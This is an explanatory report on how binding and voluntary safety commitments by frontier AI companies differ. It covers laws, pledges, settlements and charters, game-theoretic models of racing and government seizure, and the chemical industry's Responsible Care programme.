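# Binding and voluntary commitments in the governance of frontier AI companies

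## What makes a commitment binding or voluntary

A safety commitment is a promise by an AI company about how it will build, test or release its systems. The highest-stakes commitments come from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A commitment is voluntary when no law requires the company to make it or sets a penalty for changing or dropping it. It is binding when someone outside the company can enforce it through a court, a regulator or a contract.

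What counts as the frontier changes as AI advances, so lawmakers need a fixed threshold. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on catastrophic risks from AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

### One promise in five forms

A company's commitment to have an outside body test each model before release can appear in its own policy, a pledge to a government, a contract or its charter. A legislature can also write the requirement into a statute. Even if the wording were identical, who enforces the commitment, what happens if the company breaks it and who can change it would depend on which of these forms it takes.

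A company that makes a promise as its own policy usually puts it in a safety framework, a document that sets out which model capabilities the company regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, under which high capability in hacking, in biology and chemistry, or in AI self-improvement triggers stronger controls, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. If either company skipped an outside test promised in its framework, nobody could sue on the framework alone, and the company can rewrite it at any time. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018, after staff protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed the promise in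 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

A company that drops a policy can still face consequences. A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter wrote that the company looks untrustworthy to its employees and regulators, that customers may have a claim for deceptive advertising, and that investors in a listed company may have a claim for being misled. Wildeford points out that a practice most of the industry adopts can also become the standard by which courts judge negligence. All of these consequences are uncertain, though, and none is a penalty fixed in advance.

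A pledge to a government puts more pressure on a company to comply, but it is still voluntary. Seven companies made such pledges to the Biden White House in 2023, sixteen made others at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and six signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. The Biden administration was in a similar position. Its official Jeff Zients promised to use "every lever" of the federal government to enforce the 2023 pledges but added that legislation was necessary, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. Officials can favour a rival for contracts or back a harsher bill, but they cannot enforce the pledge itself in court, and any signatory can withdraw without the others' consent.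 Even with a president's signature, this is self-regulation, in which an industry writes and polices its own rules.

In a contract, the company makes a promise to a named party and gets something in return. A bank might buy access to a model on condition that an outside body has tested it. If the company supplied an untested model, the bank could end the deal or sue for its losses. A stranger harmed by the model generally could not sue on the bank's contract. Neither side can change the terms alone. A settlement is similar, but the other party is a public official. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which that office agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI had reason to bargain because attorneys general oversee charities and a nonprofit controlled the company. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures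 structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and the company changed course after the attorneys general of California and Delaware stepped in.

A charter is the founding document that defines a company's purpose and its directors' powers. Some frontier developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. If the testing promise were in the charter, shareholders could sue directors who ignored it, and whoever appoints the board could dismiss them, but the public could do neither. Changing the charter normally takes a vote of the board and the shareholders, which is harder than editing a policy but leaves the decision inside the company.

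A charter rule and a settlement can support each other, as they do at OpenAI. According to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, Delaware obtained commitments that the nonprofit alone appoints and removes the new corporation's directors, that the corporation puts public safety ahead of shareholders' interests, and that the attorney general receives advance notice of any major change in governance. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) counts twenty concessions by OpenAI to California and Delaware. The campaign considers the most important to be the requirement that directors consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to weigh purpose against profit. The right to advance notice is weaker because it gives the attorney general time to object but leaves the decision with the company.

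Only a statute binds companies that never promised anything. The legislature decides who enforces the duty and sets the penalty for a breach. In California, only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can lobby against a law or challenge it in court, but cannot repeal it. Legislators can repeal it, and Congress can also displace a state law with a federal one (federal preemption).

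### Four features that decide how far a promise binds

The form of a promise is a rough guide to its strength. Four features give a better one: specificity, verifiability, sanction and revocability.

Specificity is how exactly the wording states who must do what, and when. The sample promise is vague. The "outside body" could be a government institute or a consultancy that the company pays. "Test" could mean two months with full access to the model or an afternoon with the public version, and a model that the company uses only internally might never count as a "release". Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found similar gaps in the 2023 pledges. The companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, but did not say how the results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outsiders would test the final version or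 only an earlier one.

Verifiability is the chance that an outsider can find out whether a company kept a commitment. A company's own report provides the least verifiability. An external auditor, which checks whether the company's controls work as it says, provides more. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside the company, might notice a skipped test that no report mentioned. Employees are another source of information, and California prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report violations of SB 53 to the authorities.

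What a check reveals also depends on who carries it out. Under the 2026 accord, companies are to work with an "independent external auditor", who assesses whether their internal controls are effective (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). An auditor could do that job well without testing any particular model before release.

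A sanction is the loss that follows a breach. Its deterrent effect depends on the size of the loss multiplied by the chance of detection, so a heavy penalty for a breach nobody can observe deters little. Legal sanctions can also be small. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the main duties, and a smaller share for larger companies. Losing a large customer or several senior researchers over a broken policy could easily cost a company more.

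Revocability covers who can withdraw or change a promise and how easily. A promise that is easy to revoke is weak, though there is a case for allowing some changes. Wildeford argues that rules written before anyone understands a technology often don't work as intended, and that companies can first show which practices work by adopting them voluntarily. On this view, a testing promise might start as one company's policy, spread as a pledge, and become law once testers have learned how to do the job. Wildeford doubts that AI will develop slowly enough for all those steps.

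A commitment can be strong on one of the four features and weak on another. SB 53 is a statute backed by a fine, but its requirements are unspecific. Large developers must publish a framework describing their approach to ten topics, including the use of outside assessors, but an analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for these plans. A company that used no outside assessors would have to disclose this but would not have to hire any. The voluntary Seoul commitments were more demanding on paper. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, signatories agreed to state the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not control its risks.

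The White House accord similarly combines exact deadlines with voluntary pledges. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

A commitment can be legally binding even when the company is free to withdraw it. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If that framework includes a promise of outside testing, skipping a test violates state law. But the company may remove the promise, provided that it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

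Being binding and being credible are different properties of a commitment. A commitment is credible if others can believe it because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. A law with a trivial fine may not be credible, while a voluntary policy may be if a company has staked its reputation with customers and staff on it.

### From licensing to ownership

Once a government enforces a promise about testing, it can also start to make the decisions that the test informs. The Cairo Review describes a staged escalation from visibility through conditional permission and operational integration to outright nationalisation. With shareholding as a separate step, the sequence looks like this:

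| Step | What the government can do | What becomes of the outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | See test results, incidents and large computing clusters | The company passes the results to officials |
| Licensing | Hold back a release or limit who may use a model | Officials can make a good result a condition of release |
| Operational direction | Claim computing capacity and models for defence or intelligence work | Officials can choose the testers and classify what they find |
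| Shareholding | Vote its shares and fill board seats | The government's directors can press for the test or against it |
| Ownership | Make every decision | The state checks its own models unless it invites someone else to |

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company's ownership or full control to the state. Soft nationalisation is growing state control over a company that stays in private ownership, through contracts, orders, approvals or minority stakes. Writers disagree about what the second term covers. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, sorts the possible measures into thirteen groups, from ordinary oversight to shareholding, and predicts that the boundary between regulation and nationalisation will blur. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses "soft" only for equity stakes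 and wealth-sharing partnerships. A licensing rule is therefore an early step in soft nationalisation by the essay's definition but ordinary regulation by the R Street Institute's, so people who agree on what a government has done can still disagree about whether soft nationalisation has begun.

A government can also have a great deal of control over a company without owning shares in it, for example by deciding when a model may go on sale. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed AI sovereign wealth fund is a borderline case between private and government control. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) explains that the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their equity, and that newer companies would owe it once their yearly AI sales reached $200 million. The government would use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions it thought harmful,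 according to the Cato Institute (2026). Half of each company would remain privately owned, but its managers could do little that the government opposed.

### 2023 to December 2026

Pledges, state laws and federal interventions have accumulated side by side:

- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary safety pledges to the White House.
- October 2023: President Biden orders developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government.
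- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a broader forerunner of SB 53.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- October 2025: OpenAI settles the terms of its restructuring with California and Delaware.
- Early 2026: The Pentagon and Anthropic clash over military uses of Anthropic's models.
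- Mid-2026: An executive order creates a voluntary route for government access to models before release, and the government temporarily restricts access to Anthropic's Fable 5.
- September to December 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord and then agree to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

These events raise two questions. The first is which form of commitment, binding or voluntary, changes what frontier developers do, and how much it burdens them and hinders innovation. The second is how each form affects the chance that a government eventually takes over the developers.

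## Models of promises, competition and government seizure

Keeping a safety pledge takes time and money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor, and there is little evidence on how well voluntary measures work in the long run. Economists and game theorists have built simplified models of when companies can keep their promises under this kind of pressure. Governments also make promises, such as not to seize a company once it has invested, and similar models help explain when companies can believe them. The payoffs, costs and probabilities in the worked examples are illustrative and do not measure any real company or government.

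### A pledge between two companies

Suppose two companies have each promised to have an outside body test every model before release. Each must decide whether to keep the promise without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one company's payoff, and the game is the same for its rival.

| | Rival keeps the pledge | Rival breaks the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the pledge | 3 | 0 |
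| Company breaks the pledge | 5 | 1 |

If the rival keeps its pledge, the company gets 5 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival breaks its pledge, the company gets 1 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it. Breaking the pledge is better in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. Both companies therefore break their pledges and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept them.

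Suppose a company now pays a penalty F if it is caught breaking the pledge, and the chance of detection is p, so the expected penalty is pF. Breaking the pledge then yields 5 - pF against a rival that keeps its pledge and 1 - pF against a rival that breaks it. Keeping the pledge yields 3 and 0 in those two cases, so it is better when pF > 2 in the first case and when pF > 1 in the second. Keeping is therefore dominant once pF exceeds 2. If the chance of detection is 0.4, F must exceed 5. If the chance is 0.1, F must exceed 20, so better auditing can substitute for a heavier penalty.

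A penalty that is too small can leave careful companies worse off than careless ones. If pF is 1.5, a company does best by breaking its pledge when its rival keeps its own, and by keeping its pledge when its rival breaks its own. In the stable outcome, one company keeps its pledge and gets 0, while the other breaks its pledge and gets 3.5. The result is similar if the penalty applies to only one company, perhaps because the other is in a foreign country. The company that is exempt breaks its pledge, and the one subject to the penalty keeps its pledge and gets 0.

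F can include lost customers and staff as well as fines, so the same condition applies to a voluntary pledge.

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly may also keep a pledge without any penalty. Suppose two companies play the same game with every new model, and each keeps its pledge until the other breaks it, then breaks its own in every later round. Let d be the value a company places today on a payoff of 1 in the next round. Keeping the pledge forever yields 3 in each round, which is worth 3/(1 - d) today. Breaking it yields 5 now and 1 in each later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 - d). Keeping the pledge is at least as good when d is 0.5 or more. If a breach stays hidden for one extra round, the company that broke its pledge gets 5 twice, and d must be at least about 0.71. Secrecy therefore makes a voluntary pledge harder to sustain.

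Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a more realistic setting. They model two profit-maximising companies that can change their speed of development at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading company's capabilities exceed the level that safety knowledge can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one company would do better by slowing down. The leader can instead stop some distance above the safe level and wait for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. This restraint is easier to sustain when safety knowledge advances faster and companies are more patient.

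At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, so what each company does depends on what it expects of the other. Even an unenforceable pledge might help here by giving both companies a reason to expect restraint. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A duty to disclose internal capabilities could therefore support a voluntary slowdown without limiting the pace of development directly. In this model, companies would have no reason to slow down if the disaster harmed only outsiders.

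### Racing by cutting safety

In the pledge game a company either keeps its promise or breaks it, but real developers can also cut corners to varying degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each choosing how much safety to give up for speed.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c - s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 - s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 - e, where e stands for enmity, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

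If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team weighs the expected gain from a small cut in safety against the expected loss. A cut of size x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ. At safety level s and enmity e, winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is xse/μ. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by x if the team wins. Each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is x/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). In equilibrium, every team chooses this safety level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A higher μ raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

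Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their equations give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

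Knowing a rival's capabilities raises the danger in Armstrong's model, while hidden capabilities raise it in Fudenberg and Koh's. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can only respond by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep watching each other, and each can punish the other for speeding up by doing the same. Frontier developers release AI models repeatedly, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption, unless one of them thinks the next AI model will decide who wins the race.

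The model of Armstrong and colleagues does not include promises, but its equations can be used to test one. Take two teams with e and μ both equal to 1, so that each would normally choose a safety level of 0.5. Suppose one team commits to complete safety and the other believes it. The other team then does best by raising its own safety to about 0.82, since it can now win without giving up as much safety. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%, and the committed team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. But the committed team could raise its payoff further, to 0.43, by secretly lowering its safety to about 0.70. The promise is therefore credible only if something prevents the team from breaking it.

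A one-sided promise achieves less in a model with a large prize for arriving early. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use to make models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

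In Gan's model, a company accepts an extra month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard (roughly, the danger added up over time) by at least Nr + κ(N - 1)π. N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The cost of waiting is multiplied by N because each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With three companies and Gan's values of 0.25% for r, 0.075 for κ and 0.5 for π, the required reduction is about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule that slows every company equally, none loses its place, and the required reduction falls to 0.25 points.

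In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the companies jointly, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one company slows to the speed the rule would set, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule's.

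Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which requires audits but does not address speed. If the accord led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but companies would respond to the lower danger by racing faster. Writing the accord into law would make its audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its speed, so in this model what a commitment covers matters as much as whether it is binding.

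The size of these effects depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule still lowers the chance of catastrophe, to about 4%, but there is much less to gain. The 69-month rule is also extreme, since it leaves 0.06% of computing power for capability research. Among rules that delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than a year, the best still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. Gan also leaves out consumers' benefits, so the model doesn't show whether the delay would be worth the innovation the public would lose.

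### Signed pledges and blanket rules

A rule that slows everyone can do harm if the technology is less dangerous than the regulator thinks. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares a blanket penalty for risky development with a pledge that companies can choose to sign.

In their model, pairs of teams race to complete a fixed number of development steps. In each round, a team can work safely, which costs c and moves it forward at speed 1, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed s. The teams share a small market benefit each round in proportion to their speed. The first team to finish wins a large prize B, and teams that tie share it. A team that wins by working unsafely loses everything with probability r.

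When the prize, B, is much larger than the benefits along the way, those benefits can be ignored. Two safe teams then get B/2 each. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast but keep the prize only with probability 1 - r, so over the same period each gets (1 - r)sB/2 on average. Both teams are better off taking the risk when (1 - r)s > 1, which means r < 1 - 1/s.

To model which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues assume a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whoever does better. Against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals, a safe team earns B/2 from the safe ones and nothing from the unsafe ones, who beat it to the prize. An unsafe team earns (1 - r)sB from the safe ones and half as much from the unsafe ones. Safe work therefore spreads only when r > 1 - 1/(3s).

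If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work (s = 1.5), the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, both teams take the risk and benefit from it. Above 78%, they learn to work safely without being told. Between the two, they face a dilemma, because unsafe work spreads even though both teams would be better off if both worked safely.

A penalty that slows every unsafe team helps in the dilemma range. But if it is strong and easy to apply, it also suppresses risk-taking when the risk is below 33%, where the teams would gain from it. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by penalising only races in the dilemma range, but early in a technology's development nobody may know how risky it is.

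The alternative is to let each pair of teams decide whether to sign a pledge to work safely. If both sign and one breaks the pledge, either the other team or an outside institution slows the cheat down. If either team refuses to sign, it isn't punished, and both are free to work unsafely. In the simulations, teams that openly refuse to sign take over when the risk is low. In the lower part of the dilemma range, teams that sign, keep their word and punish cheats take over. At higher risk, most teams work safely without signing anything. The pledge thus makes teams safer in the dilemma range without discouraging useful risks elsewhere.

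This supports enforceable agreements. Teams can choose whether to sign the pledges, but once two teams have signed, a breach brings a penalty, so the pledges are more like a contract than like the White House accord. Han and colleagues also find that when punishing a team for breaking its pledge slows both teams equally, some teams sign in bad faith and then work unsafely.

The advantage over blanket rules depends on three further assumptions. First, the regulator cannot tell a low-risk race from a dangerous one. If it could, it would apply its penalty only to the dangerous races. Second, signatories are released from their pledge when a rival refuses to sign. Otherwise they would lose to every refuser, as a safe team does in the basic race. Third, teams can see whether a rival has kept its word.

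The model leaves out harm to the public, an omission that matters more for frontier AI. In the model, a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, so "better for everyone" means better for the racing teams. If a disaster also caused the public a loss of H, unsafe work would be better overall only if r < (1 - 1/s) × B/(B + H). If the public's loss were nine times the prize, the threshold would fall from 33% to 3.3%. Races with a risk between those two figures would look like useful innovation to the companies but harm society. Companies in such a race would refuse to sign, and their refusal would count as a success in the model. The case for a blanket rule is much stronger when outsiders bear most of the harm.

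The models also assume that people respond to risks and penalties roughly as the calculations predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with pairs of human players. In each round, players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more immediately. Unsafe moves raised the winner's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either.

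The odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high when the rival's previous move had been unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their main predictions had failed, and the players were individuals in a short game. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that raising F will always have the effect that the condition pF > 2 implies. If companies mostly react to each other, a rule that reassures each of them about its rivals' conduct may work better than a larger threat against each one.

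### Pledges that keep stricter laws away

A company may make a pledge to prevent stricter legislation as well as to improve safety. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that restrain themselves for this reason. In the model, the public can obtain a law only by organising a costly political campaign. If companies voluntarily do enough of what the law would require, the additional gain from a law no longer justifies the cost of campaigning for it.

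Suppose a safety law would benefit the public by 10 and a campaign to pass it would cost the public 4. Without self-regulation, the public campaigns and ends up with 6. If companies adopt voluntary measures worth 6, a law would add only 4, which the cost of the campaign would cancel out, so the public has no reason to campaign. The public still ends up with 6, and the companies are better off if their measures cost less than the law would have.

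The companies offer more when the threat is more serious. If a campaign would cost the public 8, voluntary measures worth 2 are enough to prevent it. If it would cost more than 10, the companies need not offer anything. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this in American industry, where companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more when membership of conservation groups, a sign of the threat of regulation, was higher. On this view, voluntary measures work partly because there is a credible threat of binding rules.

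Society can still lose if the public misjudges what it is getting. Measures that seem worth 6 but are really worth 2 will still prevent the campaign, and leave the public with only 2. Companies might also withdraw their measures later, and the public won't start a new campaign if political attention has moved on and the cost has risen from 4 to 12. Finally, the people at risk may not be the people who would campaign. A law might protect foreigners or future generations, who have no vote, and companies can prevent the law without offering them anything.

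In practice, modest voluntary commitments may be enough to prevent stricter regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The experiments do not establish whether these groups were wrong to be satisfied. But they suggest a trade-off for AI pledges, because broad participation makes a pledge more useful for restraining a race between companies and also more effective at preventing a law.

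### The government's own promise

Frontier developers spend heavily on data centres and research before they know what the government will do with the results. A government that wants this investment has good reason to promise that it will leave the companies alone, but less reason to keep the promise once they have spent the money.

Economists call this time inconsistency, following *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). A policy is time-inconsistent if it is best to announce in advance but no longer best to carry out when the time comes. The paper's clearest example is patents. A government encourages invention by promising inventors a temporary monopoly. Once the invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. A government that always did what was best at the moment would cancel the patent, and inventors who expected this would invent less.

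Kydland and Prescott stress that even a sensible, far-sighted official can get a better result, by the official's own standards, under a rule that removes the choice of policy later. People act on what they expect, so tomorrow's policy affects today's decisions. By tomorrow those decisions have been made, so an official choosing afresh doesn't take that effect into account.

Expectations can also encourage investment that the government does not want. In another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government does not want houses built on a flood plain and says it will not pay for flood defences. People build there anyway because they know the government will protect the houses once they exist. By the same logic, a company that expected the state to rescue it after a disaster might take more risks, even if officials said there would be no rescue.

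Economists call it hold-up when one party can exploit another's sunk investment in this way. Suppose a developer's data centre costs 100 and will return 180 if the government leaves the company alone, or 60 if the government seizes it. The company makes a profit of 80 in the first case and a loss of 40 in the second. If q is the chance of seizure, its expected profit is 80(1 - q) - 40q, or 80 - 120q, so it will invest only if q is below two thirds.

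Suppose a binding safety rule would cost the company 20 but make seizure less likely, perhaps because officials who can block a dangerous model feel less need to own its developer. Each reduction of 0.1 in q raises expected profit by 12, so the rule pays for itself only if it lowers q by more than 20/120, or one sixth. If q fell from 0.4 to 0.2, expected profit would rise from 32 to 36. If it fell only to 0.3, expected profit would drop to 24. If a company already puts the chance of seizure below one sixth, the reduction in seizure risk would not cover the rule's cost, even if the rule eliminated that risk.

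The condition is slightly different when the danger of seizure is high enough to prevent investment. At q = 0.7, the company would expect to lose 4 without the rule, so it does not build. With the rule, its expected profit is 60 - 120q, so it builds only if q falls below 0.5. The calculation covers only the company's interest, and a rule that makes the public much safer could be worth having even if the company loses by it.

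*Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem* (Shotts 2015) models the government's decision whether to seize a company, which determines q. Let P be the company's future profits and t the tax rate. A government that leaves the company alone collects tP. If it seizes the company, it gets aP, where a measures how well the government can run the business. It also gains political benefits B, such as popularity with voters, and suffers political damage C, such as the anger of employees or allies. It seizes the company if aP + B - C > tP.

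If P is 100, the tax rate is 20% and the government could run the company half as well as its owners, seizure brings in 50 and taxation 20. The political costs must then exceed the political benefits by at least 30 to prevent a takeover. If key researchers would resign, reducing a to 0.1, seizure would bring in only 10, and the government would go ahead only if the political benefits exceeded the costs by more than 10. Higher taxes can also protect a company, because the government already receives more of what it would gain by taking over. The formula only covers money and politics, but a government that feared a catastrophe or a foreign rival might count control of the models as a large part of B, and seize a company even if it expected to run it badly.

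The power to seize can hurt the government that holds it. Shotts points out that if a company expects the government to seize its investment and cannot recover the cost quickly, it does not invest, and the government collects nothing. In that case, both sides would be better off if the government could commit not to seize. A statute can only partly bind the government, because a later legislature can repeal it.

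The hope of further investment can keep a government from seizing a company's output, even without a law against it. In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, Thomas and Worrall (1990) model a company that invests in a foreign country year after year and stops if the government ever seizes its output. The government must weigh what it can take now against everything it would receive later. In the best arrangement, investment starts low and increases over time, and most of the payments to the government come late, which gives it a reason not to seize output earlier.

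This restraint disappears if there is a known last round. The government would seize the company in that round, and the company would expect this and not invest. A government that expects to need each new generation of AI models from the same developers has a reason not to seize them, while one that believes the next model will be decisive has much less reason to hold back. An American developer's threat to stop investing is also weaker against the American government than a foreign investor's would be, because moving its data centres and staff abroad would be slow and the government might forbid it.

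Seizure can also be gradual. Schnitzer (1996), in *Expropriation and Control Rights*, studies "creeping expropriation", in which a government takes more and more of an investment's value after the investor has committed the money. The investor can use its remaining control over the business to defend itself. Schnitzer finds that this can lead to too little investment or too much, depending on the investor's bargaining position, so fear of soft nationalisation would not necessarily reduce spending on AI.

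The race models do not include government seizure, and in the hold-up models a company's safety measures do not affect the chance of it. Yet a serious accident at one company could lead a government to seize all of them. Suppose there are three equally risky companies and a 30% chance that one of them has such an accident. The government seizes all three with a probability of 90% after an accident and 10% otherwise, so the overall probability of seizure, q, is 0.34. A safety rule that binds all three companies cuts the chance of an accident to 6% and q to about 0.15. Because q falls by more than one sixth, the rule is worth its cost of 20 to each company. If only one company adopts the same measures, the chance of an accident falls to 22% and q to about 0.28. That company still pays 20 but gains less than 8, so it would reject the measures as a voluntary policy even though it would support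 a law that imposed them on all three.

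## What other industries show about self-regulation and state takeover

Older industries offer some evidence on how voluntary commitments and state takeovers work in practice. American chemical companies and nuclear power operators each set up a safety programme after a disaster, with very different results. The US government has taken control of railways, telephone lines and steel mills, and it ran atomic energy as a state monopoly before letting private companies in.

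### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbours. The codes prescribed procedures but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, and a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association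 could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody for this in the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members across 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

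Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. After it began, members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors, by about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly changes. The average non-member's yearly cut in emissions was about 11 percentage points larger after 1990 than before, while the average member's was less than 2 points larger. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that had little to do with the programme.

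King and Lenox's explanation is that a heavy polluter could hide behind its membership, looking like everyone else and pointing to the membership if an accident led to a lawsuit. They are cautious about saying the programme made members worse. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more accurately.

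Self-selection is a further difficulty, because companies that expect trouble cutting pollution may be the ones that join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. One of their methods relies on companies joining as a whole. Pressure from regulators on a company's New Jersey plant may push the company to join the programme, but does not directly change emissions at its Louisiana plant. If those emissions change anyway, the programme is a plausible cause.

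Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that plants owned by members of Responsible Care released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. The difference equals about four years of the industry's average progress. In an earlier version of the paper, with a smaller sample, they found no average difference in pollution per employee, and they found a 7 to 9% increase in toxic air pollution with only some of their methods. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that the program increased it.

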